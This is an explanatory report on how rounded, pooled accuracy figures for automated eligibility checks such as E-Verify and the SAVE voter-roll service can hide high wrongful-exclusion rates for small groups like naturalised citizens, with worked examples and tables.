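# How accuracy figures for automated eligibility decisions can hide wrongful exclusion of particular groups

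## How an eligibility classifier decides and how it errs

An eligibility classifier sorts people into eligible and not eligible. Governments use these systems to help decide who may vote, take a job or draw a benefit. Companies use them to decide who may enter a programme, or which users to treat as children. The people who run these systems often defend them by citing only their accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. A system can be 98% or 99% accurate and still turn away eligible members of one small group many times as often as other eligible people.

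### From a person's details to a yes or no

*Classification*, a chapter in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes a classifier as a function that takes observable information about a person and returns a guess about something that cannot be observed. An eligibility classifier uses information the operator asks for or has on file, such as a declared income, a date of birth, a photograph or a register entry, to guess whether the person is eligible. Its output is a yes or a no. In most schemes the true answer already exists when the decision is made, since the applicant's income either is or is not under the limit. The operator relies on a guess because checking every case thoroughly would cost too much.

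Classifiers differ in how they get from the details to the answer:

- A learned model comes from past cases. Developers give an algorithm examples whose answers they already know, and it returns a rule for new people.
- A score with a cut-off condenses a person's details into one number and compares it with a fixed line. The proxy means test, which Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025), in *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, apply to Indonesia, estimates how poor a household is from characteristics that an official can observe.
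- A record match compares one set of records with another. The US Privacy Act, in the passage that the US Department of Labor quotes, covers computerized comparisons of this kind where their purpose is to establish or verify eligibility for benefits.

The designs overlap, because a learned model typically also produces a score and applies a cut-off to it. This cut-off, called the threshold, is the score at which the decision changes from refuse to accept, or the reverse. A person's confidence score is the number the system attaches to their result, such as 0.97.

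A classifier's score need not be learned from data. *Classification* gives the example of body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Someone could set a threshold at 30 and classify everyone above it as at risk of diabetes. This classifier would probably not be very good, and its errors would not be random, because the index tends to overstate the risk for tall people even though nobody intended to treat them differently.

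### The two errors and who bears them

A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways. False exclusion means refusing or flagging someone who is eligible, and false inclusion means accepting someone who is not.

A false exclusion leaves an eligible person without the money, the job or the vote, at least until an appeal succeeds. Wrongly flagging an eligible person also counts as a false exclusion. The UK government's Public Sector Fraud Authority (PSFA) tells fraud-detection staff that a detection result does not confirm fraud and may turn out to be legitimate activity, but the person flagged may still have to answer questions or wait for a payment.

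The cost of a false inclusion falls first on whoever funds the scheme. If the budget is fixed, a false inclusion can also deprive someone else of help. The World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* considers a programme too small to cover all the poor people in a country, where each person above the poverty line who gets in uses money that could have gone to a poor household. Reducing false inclusion in such a programme is one way to reach more of the people who need help.

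The two errors are still rarely equally serious. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, judge that denying food stamps to a family that needs them almost certainly harms society more than giving them to a family that does not. If a really good system isn't achievable, they would prefer one that errs towards paying. They explain that an operator might build the opposite because each acceptance may cost it money while the benefit goes to others, and because its supervisors may notice a wrongful payment more readily than a wrongful refusal. A mathematical model in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) gives a similar result for audits that sometimes flag honest applicants. A firm that bears none of the harm of false accusations audits little and punishes severely, while a planner who counts that harm audits more and punishes less.

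Some eligible people receive no benefits but appear in neither error count, because the system never made a decision about them. The World Bank gives the example of a household that loses income a few days before a national survey and has not yet applied for help. The survey would record the household as poor and uncovered, and analysts would count this as an exclusion error, although nobody had wrongly refused it help. Other people never apply because applying is hard. Kleven and Kopczuk (2011), in *Transfer program complexity and the take-up of social benefits*, model this as a side effect of screening. In their model, stricter checks may select recipients more accurately, but they add complexity that burdens applicants and keeps some eligible people from claiming. False exclusion, as used here, covers only people the system made a decision about, so the number of false exclusions is a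 minimum for the number of eligible people who miss out.

### Why the same mistake has opposite names

Statisticians usually call the two errors "false positive" and "false negative", but these labels cause confusion in this field because a "positive" is whatever the system is designed to detect. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray's model is designed to detect poor households, so a poor household that it classes as not poor is a false negative. *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, covers tools designed to detect incorrect payments, so a correct case that a tool flags is a false positive. Both labels may therefore describe the same kind of person, someone who is entitled to the money but whom the system has classified wrongly.

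| The person is in fact | The system | Outcome | Label if the system looks for eligible people | Label if the system looks for fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eligible | accepts | right acceptance | true positive | true negative |
| eligible | refuses or flags | false exclusion | false negative | false positive |
| not eligible | accepts | false inclusion | false positive | false negative |
| not eligible | refuses or flags | right refusal | true negative | true positive |

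The economists Kleven and Kopczuk call a wrongful rejection a Type I error and a wrongful award a Type II error. Cofone and Strandburg concede that the usual terminology is "somewhat arbitrary" and try to fix it by defining a positive decision as one that benefits the person it concerns. The terms are still easy to confuse, and their own hiring example lists qualified candidates called for interview among the false positives, although they are true positives by that definition.

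The confusion extends to thresholds. Google's machine-learning course explains that raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives and increase false negatives. A higher threshold therefore leads to more eligible people being refused if the system scores how likely people are to be eligible, but to fewer eligible people coming under suspicion if it scores how likely they are to be cheating. An operator who announces only a "stricter threshold" has not made clear whether the change will harm or help eligible people. The terms "false exclusion" and "false inclusion" keep the same meaning in both kinds of system.

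### Rates and their denominators

Each of the quantities below is a fraction, and most misunderstandings about them come from the bottom half.

- Accuracy = (right acceptances + right refusals) ÷ all decisions
- Base rate = eligible people in a group ÷ all people in that group
- False-exclusion rate = false exclusions ÷ (false exclusions + right acceptances)
- False-inclusion rate = false inclusions ÷ (false inclusions + right refusals)

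The false-exclusion rate is the share of all truly eligible people whom the system rejects, so it measures how likely an eligible applicant is to be turned away. The false-inclusion rate is the share of all truly ineligible people whom the system approves.

Published "inclusion errors" often use a different denominator from the false-inclusion rate. The *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025), guidance from the UN's World Food Programme for its country offices, gives an example in which 900 eligible and 350 ineligible people receive assistance, while 100 eligible and 350 ineligible people do not. Its exclusion error, 100 of the 1,000 eligible people or 10%, is the same as the false-exclusion rate. Its inclusion error is the share of recipients who are ineligible, which is 350 of 1,250, or 28%. The false-inclusion rate is the share of ineligible people who receive assistance,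 which is 350 of 700, or 50%. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray also calculate inclusion error as a share of recipients.

Accuracy is the fraction of all decisions that are correct, so it counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful acceptance equally. It also depends heavily on the base rate. *Classification* illustrates this with a predictor that always answers "no fatal traffic accident next year". It would almost always be right, but it would be useless for telling who is at risk. Similarly, a benefit office that accepted every applicant without reading the forms would have an accuracy equal to the base rate, which here is the share of applicants who are eligible.

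The link between accuracy and the two error rates is exact:

1 − accuracy = base rate × false-exclusion rate + (1 − base rate) × false-inclusion rate

The formula holds for a single group and for all applicants together. Many different pairs of error rates produce the same accuracy, so nobody can calculate the chance of a wrongful refusal from the accuracy figure alone.

### An invented benefit scheme

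Suppose that 100,000 people apply for a benefit and a classifier decides every case. Group A has 98,000 applicants and group B has 2,000. The base rate of eligibility is 80% in both groups. We also assume that we know every applicant's true status, which operators seldom do. As Cofone and Strandburg point out, a decision-maker who knew the right answer in each case would not need the system.

| | Group A | Group B | All applicants |
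|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Eligible | 78,400 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| Eligible, rightly accepted | 78,204 | 1,360 | 79,564 |
| Eligible, wrongly refused | 196 | 240 | 436 |
| Not eligible | 19,600 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Not eligible, rightly refused | 19,560 | 396 | 19,956 |
| Not eligible, wrongly accepted | 40 | 4 | 44 |

The system wrongly refuses 436 people and wrongly accepts 44, so 480 of its 100,000 decisions are wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 99.52%, or 100% to the nearest whole percent. Accepting everybody would have been 80% accurate, so by this measure the classifier is a large improvement.

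An eligible person in group A has a 0.25% chance of being wrongly refused (196 ÷ 78,400), or one in 400. For an eligible person in group B, the chance is 15% (240 ÷ 1,600), or roughly one in seven. The false-exclusion rate in B is therefore 60 times the rate in A. Group B makes up 2% of the applicants but accounts for 55% of the wrongful refusals (240 of 436).

Reporting the false-exclusion rate for all applicants instead of the accuracy would not help much. That rate, 436 ÷ 80,000 or 0.545%, is an average of the two group rates, weighted by each group's share of the eligible people: 0.98 × 0.25% plus 0.02 × 15%. The smaller group's 15% rate adds only 0.3 percentage points. The term "false positive rate" would add to the confusion, because its meaning depends on what the classifier is said to look for. If the office described its classifier as a search for eligible people, it could truthfully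 report a false positive rate of 0.22% (44 out of 20,000), which covers only wrongful acceptances. If it described the same classifier as a search for ineligible claims, the false positive rate would be the false-exclusion rate, 0.545%.

The smaller a group is, the more easily a pooled accuracy figure can conceal its errors. Cofone and Strandburg give an example in which an overall error rate of 10% covers an accuracy of 97% for one group and 65% for another. These figures imply that the second group is about 22% of the total. A group that large lowers overall accuracy to 90%, which may well prompt someone to ask why. Group B, at 2%, is too small to lower the figure much. If the classifier had refused all 1,600 of the group's eligible members and its other decisions had stayed the same, it would have made 1,840 errors in total, and the office could still have reported an accuracy of 98.16%.

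## Finding out what the stated figure counts

In the invented scheme, the 99.52% figure is clearly accuracy. Claims about real systems are often vaguer. An operator that says it is "99% confident" in its results may mean any of four things, only one of which is accuracy.

### Four meanings of "99% confident"

The operator may mean accuracy on a test set. In that case, the classifier's developers ran it on cases whose answers they already knew, and it got 99% of them right. The figure pools all groups in the test set, and it applies to real applicants only as far as they resemble the test cases.

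The figure may instead be the system's confidence score for one applicant. The same system may score one person 0.99 and the next 0.60. A score of 0.99 also does not guarantee that 99 of every 100 people who receive it are eligible. The operator has to check the scores against real outcomes, separately for each group.

The 99% may instead be the threshold, meaning that the office accepts only applicants who score 0.99 or more. A threshold this high can exclude many eligible people. Suppose that 1,000 applicants each score 0.98 and that the scores correctly give the probability of eligibility, so about 980 of them are eligible. The office refuses all 1,000 and so wrongly excludes about 980 people.

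The last possibility is that the figure is a statistical confidence level. Suppose the benefit office checks a random sample of 10,000 decisions and finds 48 errors. Accuracy in the sample is 99.52%, with a 99% confidence interval of about 99.34% to 99.70%. If the office drew many such samples, about 99 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The confidence level describes the estimate, so it could also be 99% for a system whose accuracy was estimated to be between 59% and 61%.

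Even when a figure clearly measures accuracy, a reader needs to know its denominator, what counts as an error, and how unresolved cases are counted. For E-Verify, the US government's system for checking new employees' right to work, different choices on these points change the number of wrongful flags tenfold.

### From a new hire's form to a final nonconfirmation

E-Verify is a record match in which an eligible person is someone with the right to work in the United States. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs it with help from the Social Security Administration (SSA). USCIS also runs SAVE, a related check on immigration status. Most employers can choose whether to use E-Verify, and 14% of them took part in June 2025, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification*. The steps below follow Westat's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012),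 one of several evaluations the research company wrote for the US government, and still broadly apply.

1. The worker and the employer fill in Form I-9, which US employers must complete for every new hire. The employer then enters the worker's name, date of birth, Social Security number and citizenship or immigration status into E-Verify.
2. The software compares these details with SSA's records. For noncitizens, and for people who say they are citizens but whose citizenship SSA cannot confirm, it also searches the records of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).
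3. If the records match, the employer receives a confirmation almost at once. If they do not, the system asks the employer to look for typing mistakes. In noncitizens' cases that fail the DHS match, a USCIS employee then searches further databases, usually within 24 hours.
4. If there is still no match, E-Verify issues a tentative nonconfirmation, also known as a mismatch. The employer must tell the worker, who can contest it by contacting SSA or DHS within eight working days.
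5. If the agency resolves the discrepancy, E-Verify confirms the worker. If the worker does not contest the mismatch, never contacts the agency or cannot prove a right to work, the system issues a final nonconfirmation, and the government expects the employer to dismiss the worker promptly.

Both kinds of nonconfirmation are false exclusions when the worker is authorised, but a tentative one may mean a morning at a government office, while a final one usually means losing the job. The manual search in step 3 prevents many false final nonconfirmations. Westat estimated that 90% of the final nonconfirmations in cases that reached USCIS were correct, and that only about 58% would have been without the search.

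### Between 72,000 and 722,000 wrongful flags

Jenks (2025) quotes the official counts for fiscal 2024 in *E-Verify*, testimony to a US House subcommittee in favour of making the system compulsory. The number of automatic confirmations can be calculated from these counts by subtraction.

| Outcome | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed automatically | 42,766,806 | 98.32% |
| Confirmed after a mismatch | 72,121 | 0.17% |
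| Mismatch not contested | 234,660 | 0.54% |
| Contested and found unauthorised | 7,323 | 0.02% |
| Unresolved or in process | 414,966 | 0.95% |
| Total | 43,495,876 | 100% |

The 72,121 people in the second row are certain false exclusions, because E-Verify flagged them and the government later confirmed their right to work. The total could be as high as 721,747 if everyone in the uncontested and unresolved rows was also authorised. This upper figure assumes that all 7,323 findings against workers who contested were correct. If all the automatic confirmations were also correct, the false-exclusion rate was between 0.17% and 1.66%, which means E-Verify wrongly flagged between about one in 590 and one in 60 authorised workers.

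Neither end of the range is likely. The top end would be right only if E-Verify had stopped almost no unauthorised workers, but Westat's *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009) estimated that it stopped a little under half of those whose details employers submitted in spring 2008. The bottom end would be right only if every authorised worker with a mismatch had been told about it and had contested it successfully. Westat assumed that employers properly informed 70% of such workers and that 92% of those informed contested successfully, so about 64% got the mismatch corrected. If that rate still held in fiscal 2024, the 72,121 corrections would imply about 112,000 wrongful flags, about 40,000 of which were never corrected. These figures are only illustrative, because Westat's assumptions are old.

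Of the 79,444 workers whose contest reached a decision, 91% turned out to be authorised. That percentage should not be applied to everyone else, because someone with no right to work has little reason to contest. But failing to contest doesn't prove that a worker is unauthorised. Jenks describes the uncontested cases as generally those of unauthorised workers, yet Westat noted that they include people whose employers never told them about the mismatch. The unresolved cases are even harder to interpret. They include cases that the employer closed because the worker had left, possibly for a better job.

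The testimony also shows how easily a denominator can change. Jenks gives the uncontested, contested and unresolved cases as 36%, 1% and 63% of all mismatches, but these are shares of only the mismatches that never ended in confirmation. The shares of all mismatches are 32%, 1% and 57%, and the remaining 10% are workers whom the government later confirmed. Jenks also describes 2.02% of new hires in the first half of fiscal 2025 as found not to be authorised, but this includes the 1.46% whose cases were unresolved or still in process. Only 0.03% had contested and lost.

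### Where the advertised 99.87% comes from

Jacobs (2023), in *E-Verify Continues To Be Employers' Best Tool to Verify Employees' Work Authorization*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours less immigration, reports an accuracy of 99.87% for fiscal 2021. The numbers given alongside it reveal the definition. E-Verify confirmed 98.48% of workers automatically, and Jacobs counts another 1.39% as people whom it "properly determined" to have no right to work. Together these make 99.87%. The missing 0.13% are workers whom E-Verify flagged and later confirmed, so the formula is:

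advertised accuracy = 1 − (cases confirmed after a mismatch ÷ all cases)

The figure is a share of all cases. A flag counts as an error only if the worker got it overturned, so an unresolved case counts as a correct refusal. Unresolved cases made up 1.08 of the 1.39 percentage points. The same calculation gives 99.83% for fiscal 2024.

Under this definition, an authorised worker who contests a mismatch and wins lowers the accuracy figure, but one who loses the job without ever hearing about the mismatch does not. If employers stopped telling workers about mismatches, nobody would contest them and E-Verify's stated accuracy would be 100%.

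Jacobs also writes that only 0.13% of the flagged cases were wrong. But 0.13% is the share of all cases in which workers were flagged and got the flag overturned. Since E-Verify flagged 1.52% of workers, workers got about 8.6% of flags overturned, or one in twelve.

The formula also assumes that every automatic confirmation is correct, but E-Verify can confirm only that a document is genuine, not that it belongs to the person presenting it. The Migration Policy Institute gives the example of a police department in Maine that hired an officer without valid work authorisation after E-Verify had cleared him. Westat estimated that the system initially confirmed 54% of unauthorised workers (plausible range 37% to 64%) in April to June 2008, mainly because of identity fraud.

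In that quarter, workers confirmed after a mismatch were 0.5% of cases, so the formula behind the 99.87% would give an accuracy of 99.5%. Westat estimated the real figure at about 96%. Authorised workers made up 93.8% of cases and had an error rate of 0.8%, while unauthorised workers made up 6.2% and had an error rate of 54%, which gives a total error rate of about 4.1%. Most of the errors were therefore false inclusions. Neither the 99.5% nor the 96% is much use for finding out how often E-Verify flagged authorised workers.

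USCIS defines error even more narrowly. In a footnote to its *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings*, it explains that it does not regard a mismatch as an error just because the worker later proves to be authorised, since E-Verify "accurately flagged a data mismatch". If a woman marries, changes her name and does not tell SSA, the name on her form will differ from the name in the record, and the software will correctly detect the difference. An engineer testing the software would count this as a success. But the employer is asking whether she may work, and she may. Under the definition used in this report, the flag is a false exclusion, whoever caused the discrepancy.

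### Which authorised workers received the flags

To compare groups, Westat used the "erroneous tentative nonconfirmation rate", the share of workers eventually confirmed by E-Verify who had first received a mismatch. It resembles a false-exclusion rate but is too low, because it omits authorised workers who never got the mismatch corrected. For all workers in April to June 2008 it was 0.5%, while the modelled rate, which is meant to include those people, was 0.8%.

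| Authorised workers | April–June 2008 | Fiscal 2009 | April–June 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citizens | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Native-born citizens | 0.1% | – | – |
| Naturalised citizens | 3.2% | – | – |
| Permanent residents | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Other authorised noncitizens | 5.3% | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Everyone | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The 2008 column comes from the earlier evaluation and the other two from the later one. The two evaluations' figures are not perfectly comparable, because Westat changed how it removed duplicate and mistaken entries. For example, the overall rate for April to June 2005 is 0.9% in the earlier evaluation and 0.7% in the later one.

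On these rounded figures, a naturalised citizen was about 32 times as likely as a native-born one to receive a wrongful mismatch in 2008. The pooled rate for citizens, 0.3%, hides this difference. By 2010 the pooled rate for citizens had fallen to 0.2%, but the rate for noncitizens other than permanent residents was 5.4%, or 27 times as high.

These rates are out of date, but people still quote them. Hahn, a lawyer at the National Immigration Law Center, used the 2008 rates in testimony to the same House hearing (*E-Verify*, 2025) but cited the 2012 evaluation as their source.

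Westat attributed the high rate for naturalised citizens largely to out-of-date records. SSA records citizenship status when it issues a Social Security number, and it learns that someone has since become a citizen only if that person reports it. DHS has naturalisation records, but many of the older ones contain no Social Security number. Citizens were not asked for their former immigration number on Form I-9, so the government could hold proof of someone's citizenship and have no way to find it. The naturalisation databases also lacked most records from before the mid-1990s and did not include people who became citizens as children when a parent naturalised.

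Noncitizens' details have to match the records of both SSA and DHS, whereas a native-born citizen's have to match only SSA's. A noncitizen's status may also change several times, and each change has to reach the right database. Westat found that the database of temporary visitors was the most error-prone. It cut off first names after 13 characters and last names after 19. Clerks typed its entries from handwritten arrival forms, on which a 4 could look like a 9. An entry usually took at least 10 to 14 days to appear, and the visitor might already have started a job by then.

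Correcting a record could also be expensive. At the time of the evaluation, USCIS charged between $330 and $460 for a name change and new documents.

### The 94% figure and its denominator

The main measure in the 2012 evaluation was the "final nonconfirmation accuracy rate", which was about 94% for fiscal 2009. This is the share of people with a final nonconfirmation who had no right to work, so it does not measure how often authorised workers were wrongly refused. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *USCIS Updates E-Verify Accuracy Statistics* (2013) warns against comparing this rate with the earlier inaccuracy rates, because it leaves out everyone E-Verify confirmed.

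USCIS states in its official summary that 94% of final nonconfirmations were correct, but the counts it gives, 176,000 of about 191,000, work out to 92%. Westat estimated in the full evaluation that 178,217 of 190,165 were correct, or 93.7%, so the summary's percentage is right, but its count of 176,000 is too low.

The other 11,948 people were authorised workers who wrongly received a final nonconfirmation. They were 6.3% of everyone refused, but about 0.15% of the 8.2 million cases that year. Opponents of E-Verify can truthfully cite the first percentage, and supporters can truthfully cite the second. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated that applying the second to the whole US labour force of July 2013 would give about 226,000 wrongful refusals.

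The comparison between groups can reverse when refusals are the denominator. In fiscal 2009, authorised noncitizens received wrongful mismatches at five times the overall rate, 1.5% against 0.3%. Yet Westat estimated that 96.4% of noncitizens' final nonconfirmations were correct, compared with 93.7% for everyone. This happens because a group with many unauthorised applicants also has many rightful refusals, which outnumber the wrongful ones. The share of final nonconfirmations that were correct was 98.1% for permanent residents but only 80.1% for other noncitizens. About one in five refusals in the latter group was therefore wrong, although that estimate has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points.

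Some reasons for refusal were far less reliable than others. When E-Verify could not find the number on a visitor's arrival form and nobody fixed the problem, only about 6% of the final nonconfirmations were right. Nearly all of the people refused on this ground, some 770 of them, were allowed to work. They were too few to change the 94% much.

The 94% also depends on an assumption about employers. Westat could count the workers who had corrected a mismatch, but not the authorised workers who had failed to, so it estimated their number from the 70% and 92% described earlier. The appendix gives the overall rate a standard error of only 0.11 percentage points, but that covers chance variation and not the possibility that the 70% is wrong. Westat estimated that the rate would have been 99% if employers had informed every worker. If employers had informed only half, the same method would give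 about 87%.

### The case for E-Verify and the later repairs

Supporters of the system argue that a mismatch is a request for information and seldom a serious burden. *Factsheet E Verify* (2023), published by NumbersUSA, a group that campaigns for lower immigration, stresses that nobody automatically loses a job over a mismatch. It says that workers have time to respond, that most cases take only a phone call, and that it is better to discover an error in SSA's records now than when applying for a pension. Jenks attributes most errors to employers who mistype details or ignore the rules, and to workers who have not reported a change of name.

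Of 115 workers who told Westat what it had cost them to resolve a mismatch, 47 had paid nothing. Most employers reported that E-Verify made no difference to their willingness to hire immigrants, but 17% had become more willing and only 2% less willing. But of 161 workers who discussed how their employer had reacted to the mismatch, 59 described a penalty such as delayed training or unpaid work. These interviews came from a small study that many employers had refused to join, and Westat suspected that the employers that took part followed the rules better than the rest.

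Westat argued that equal error rates for all citizenship groups are not a practical goal. A native-born citizen has to prove a place of birth to SSA only once, while a noncitizen's right to work can begin, end or change. This is a good reason to expect some gap between citizens and noncitizens, but a much weaker reason to accept the gap between native-born and naturalised citizens, who have the same permanent right to work.

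USCIS also made its clearest improvement on that gap. In May 2008 it began to search naturalisation records automatically whenever SSA could not confirm someone's citizenship, and it later added passport data. Jenks quotes the agency's estimate that citizenship mismatches fell by about 39% as a result. If the 3.2% rate for naturalised citizens fell by as much, it would still be about 2%, roughly 20 times the native-born rate. This is a rough guide at best, because the 39% also covers rightful mismatches and the new search was already running for part of that quarter. Even with the search in place, unconfirmed citizenship accounted for 35% of all wrongful final nonconfirmations in fiscal 2009.

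Other changes deal with typing errors and missing notices. E-Verify now prompts employers to recheck their entries before it issues a mismatch, and since 2011 workers have been able to run the check on themselves before applying for a job. USCIS also began emailing workers directly about mismatches, but only if the worker chooses to give an email address on Form I-9 and the employer enters it.

A final nonconfirmation can be wrong even when the worker has done everything required. USCIS announced on the programme's website, E-Verify (2025), that a technical fault had affected mismatches referred to SSA between 9 April and 5 May 2025. Some workers may have received a final nonconfirmation after going to an SSA office to resolve the problem. AILA's *E‑Verify Alert Regarding Mismatch Case Issue* (2025) reproduces the notice, in which USCIS advised employers not to dismiss anyone because of such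 a result. Hahn told Congress that workers have no formal way to appeal against a wrongful final nonconfirmation, though USCIS had listed a review process among its improvements more than a decade earlier.

It is hard to know how well the repairs have worked. According to the National Immigration Forum's *Error Rates in E-Verify*, USCIS has not included a rate of wrongful final nonconfirmations in its performance report since 2009. In November 2025, Hahn accepted that error rates had fallen since the 2012 evaluation, but said that evaluation was still the most recent independent one. E-Verify handled about five times as many cases in fiscal 2024 as in the year Westat studied, and the fiscal 2024 counts Jenks quotes are not broken down by citizenship.

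## Undoing the rounding

Many operators publish only one accuracy figure for everyone. A reader who also knows the number of decisions and a particular group's share of them can work out the highest error rate that the figure allows for that group.

### From the printed figure to a number of errors

Operators often round accuracy to a whole percentage. Undoing the rounding takes three steps:

1. Find the range of values that round to the printed figure. It extends half a unit of the last printed digit in each direction, so "99%" covers 98.5% to 99.5%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so "100%" covers 99.5% to 100%.
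2. Subtract both ends of the range from 100% to get the error rate. For "99%" this is 0.5% to 1.5%.
3. Multiply by the number of decisions. In 100,000 decisions, "99%" means between 500 and 1,500 errors.

| Printed accuracy | True accuracy | Error rate | Errors in 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 97.5% to 98.5% | 1.5% to 2.5% | 1,500 to 2,500 |
| 99% | 98.5% to 99.5% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 500 to 1,500 |
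| 99.9% | 99.85% to 99.95% | 0.05% to 0.15% | 50 to 150 |
| 100% | 99.5% to 100% | 0% to 0.5% | 0 to 500 |
| 100.0% | 99.95% to 100% | 0% to 0.05% | 0 to 50 |

An accuracy of "100%", rounded to the nearest whole number, is a weaker guarantee than "99.9%", because it allows up to 500 errors instead of 150. The benefit office in the invented scheme made 480 errors and could still print "100%". If it had printed one decimal place, 99.5%, readers would have known that it made between 450 and 550 errors.

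The ranges assume that the operator rounded to the nearest unit. If it rounded up instead, "99%" could mean anything above 98%. "More than 99%" gives only a lower limit, and "up to 99%" gives no lower limit.

Large changes in the number of errors also look small when accuracy is near 100%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it cuts the errors in 100,000 decisions by 90%, from 1,000 to 100. If both figures are rounded, the true reduction could be anywhere from 70% (from 500 errors to 150) to 97% (from 1,500 to 50). A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the errors. Error rates are therefore better than accuracy for comparing two systems.

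### The worst case for one group

Let *e* be the error rate over all decisions and *s* the group's share of those decisions. Let *g* be the error rate inside the group and *h* the error rate for everyone else. The overall rate is the weighted average of the two:

*e* = *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

The error rate for everyone else cannot be negative, so the group's part of the sum, *s* × *g*, cannot be larger than *e*. Dividing by *s* gives the bound:

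*g* ≤ *e* ÷ *s*

The group's error rate reaches this limit when the system makes no mistakes about anyone else. If the division gives more than 100%, the accuracy figure does not limit the group's error rate.

In the invented scheme, group B is 2% of the applicants. An accuracy printed as "100%" can mean an overall error rate of up to 0.5%. If all the errors fell on group B, its error rate could be as high as 0.5% ÷ 2%, or 25%, which is 500 errors among the group's 2,000 applicants. The classifier actually made 244 errors in group B, a rate of 12.2%, or about half the worst case.

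The bound on the false-exclusion rate is higher, because only eligible people can be wrongly excluded. Group B has 1,600 eligible members, so 500 wrongful refusals would be a rate of 31%, compared with the true rate of 15%. If only 200 members had been eligible, the office could have refused all of them and still printed "100%".

If a group's share of applicants is no larger than the overall error rate, every decision about that group could be wrong. With a printed accuracy of "99%", this is possible for any group that makes up 1.5% of applicants or less. To guarantee by accuracy alone that no more than 1% of decisions about group B were wrong, the office would need an overall accuracy of at least 99.98%.

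The bound is a maximum, not an estimate. A high value means the published figure is consistent with the system treating the group badly, but doesn't prove that it does.

### What the 98% for SAVE covers

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements service (SAVE) is the USCIS system that agencies use to check a person's citizenship or immigration status. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists Medicaid, driver's licences and federal food and housing assistance among the programmes that use it. Election offices seldom used it before 2025. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) explains that SAVE then charged a fee, accepted one person at a time and required an immigration number that election offices rarely had. In 2025 USCIS dropped the fee, allowed bulk uploads and let states search by Social Security number, so states could check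 their whole voter rolls.

The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) describes how a SAVE search works. SAVE first compares the voter's details with Social Security records. If the details match but the records do not confirm citizenship, and an immigration number is available, it checks 16 more federal systems. An analyst then manually reviews any cases still unconfirmed, using paper records if necessary. If the analyst cannot confirm citizenship, SAVE prompts the state to ask the voter for proof. On a voter roll, a false exclusion is therefore a citizen whom SAVE returns as a possible noncitizen.

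The official accuracy figure covers only the manual reviews. The Washington Times (2026) reported that it fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025 and that the Department of Homeland Security had cut its target from 99% to 97%, which allows three times as many errors. As reported, the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, but because the figures are rounded, it could have barely moved from 1.5% or risen fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5%. USCIS told Congress that cases had become more complex and that it had lost experienced staff.

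The newspaper added that the one-point fall amounts to thousands of citizens being flagged. Checking this requires the number of manual reviews, which the article does not give. The 98% cannot be applied to all 60 million voter queries, because one per cent of them would be 600,000 people, and by March 2026 SAVE had helped to flag only a little over 25,000.

The US housing department also seems to have applied an older version of the figure too broadly, using a 1% error rate in its analysis of a proposed rule. EPIC (2026), a privacy group suing over SAVE, objected that the statistic had nothing to do with how well SAVE verifies US citizenship. It also pointed to GAO's finding that USCIS had no adequate way to make sure agencies completed the extra verification steps. If an agency skips those steps, the applicant does not get the manual review, however accurate it is.

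### Ten thousand flags in 49.5 million records

By January 2026, states had run about 49.5 million voter registrations through SAVE, and the government had referred about 10,000 people to investigators as possible noncitizens. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, a FactCheck.org article, cites these figures from the New York Times. If all 10,000 flags were wrong, SAVE would still have been accurate for 99.98% of records, provided it had missed no noncitizens. Its accuracy would stay above 99.9% even if it had also missed 39,000 noncitizens.

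If every flag was right and SAVE missed nobody, the accuracy would be 100%. If the states had never used SAVE and left all 10,000 noncitizens on the rolls, the rolls would again be 99.98% accurate. Accuracy over all records is therefore almost the same for a perfect check as for a useless one.

The worst-case bound limits the error rate for larger groups. With an overall error rate of 0.02%, a group that makes up 10% of the records could have an error rate of at most 0.2%, and a group that makes up 1% could have at most 2%. So even if every flag was wrong, SAVE cannot have flagged most naturalised citizens. But it could have wrongly flagged everyone in a group as small as 0.02% of the records, or about 10,000 people. One such group could be the naturalised citizens whose Social Security record is out of date and whose immigration number USCIS cannot find.

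The count of 10,000 may also be too low, since it covers only referrals to investigators, not everyone whom SAVE failed to confirm. In Utah alone, SAVE left 8,836 voters listed as potential noncitizens.

Accuracy figures depend heavily on which records a state checks. Missouri searched only about 6,000 voters, whom it already had some reason to doubt, according to a February 2026 investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. Corrections cut the list of flagged voters from 691 to 133 in St. Louis County and from 74 to 33 in Boone County. The 599 flags withdrawn in these two counties equal about 10% of all the voters the state had searched, so the first results were at most about 90% accurate. A state that checks its whole roll will get a much higher figure from the same software, because most people on the roll are easy cases.

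### How many of the flagged voters were citizens

Local officials checked flagged voters against driver's licence records and registration forms, or wrote to them. The share of flagged voters who turned out to be citizens varies widely.

| Place | Flagged | Found to be citizens, or removed from a corrected list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 97 counties that checked | – | – | over 5% |
| Travis County, Texas (The Texas Tribune) | 97 | 11 | 11% |
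| Travis County, Texas (The Washington Times) | 97 | 65 | 67% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Utah | 8,836 | 8,350 | 94% |

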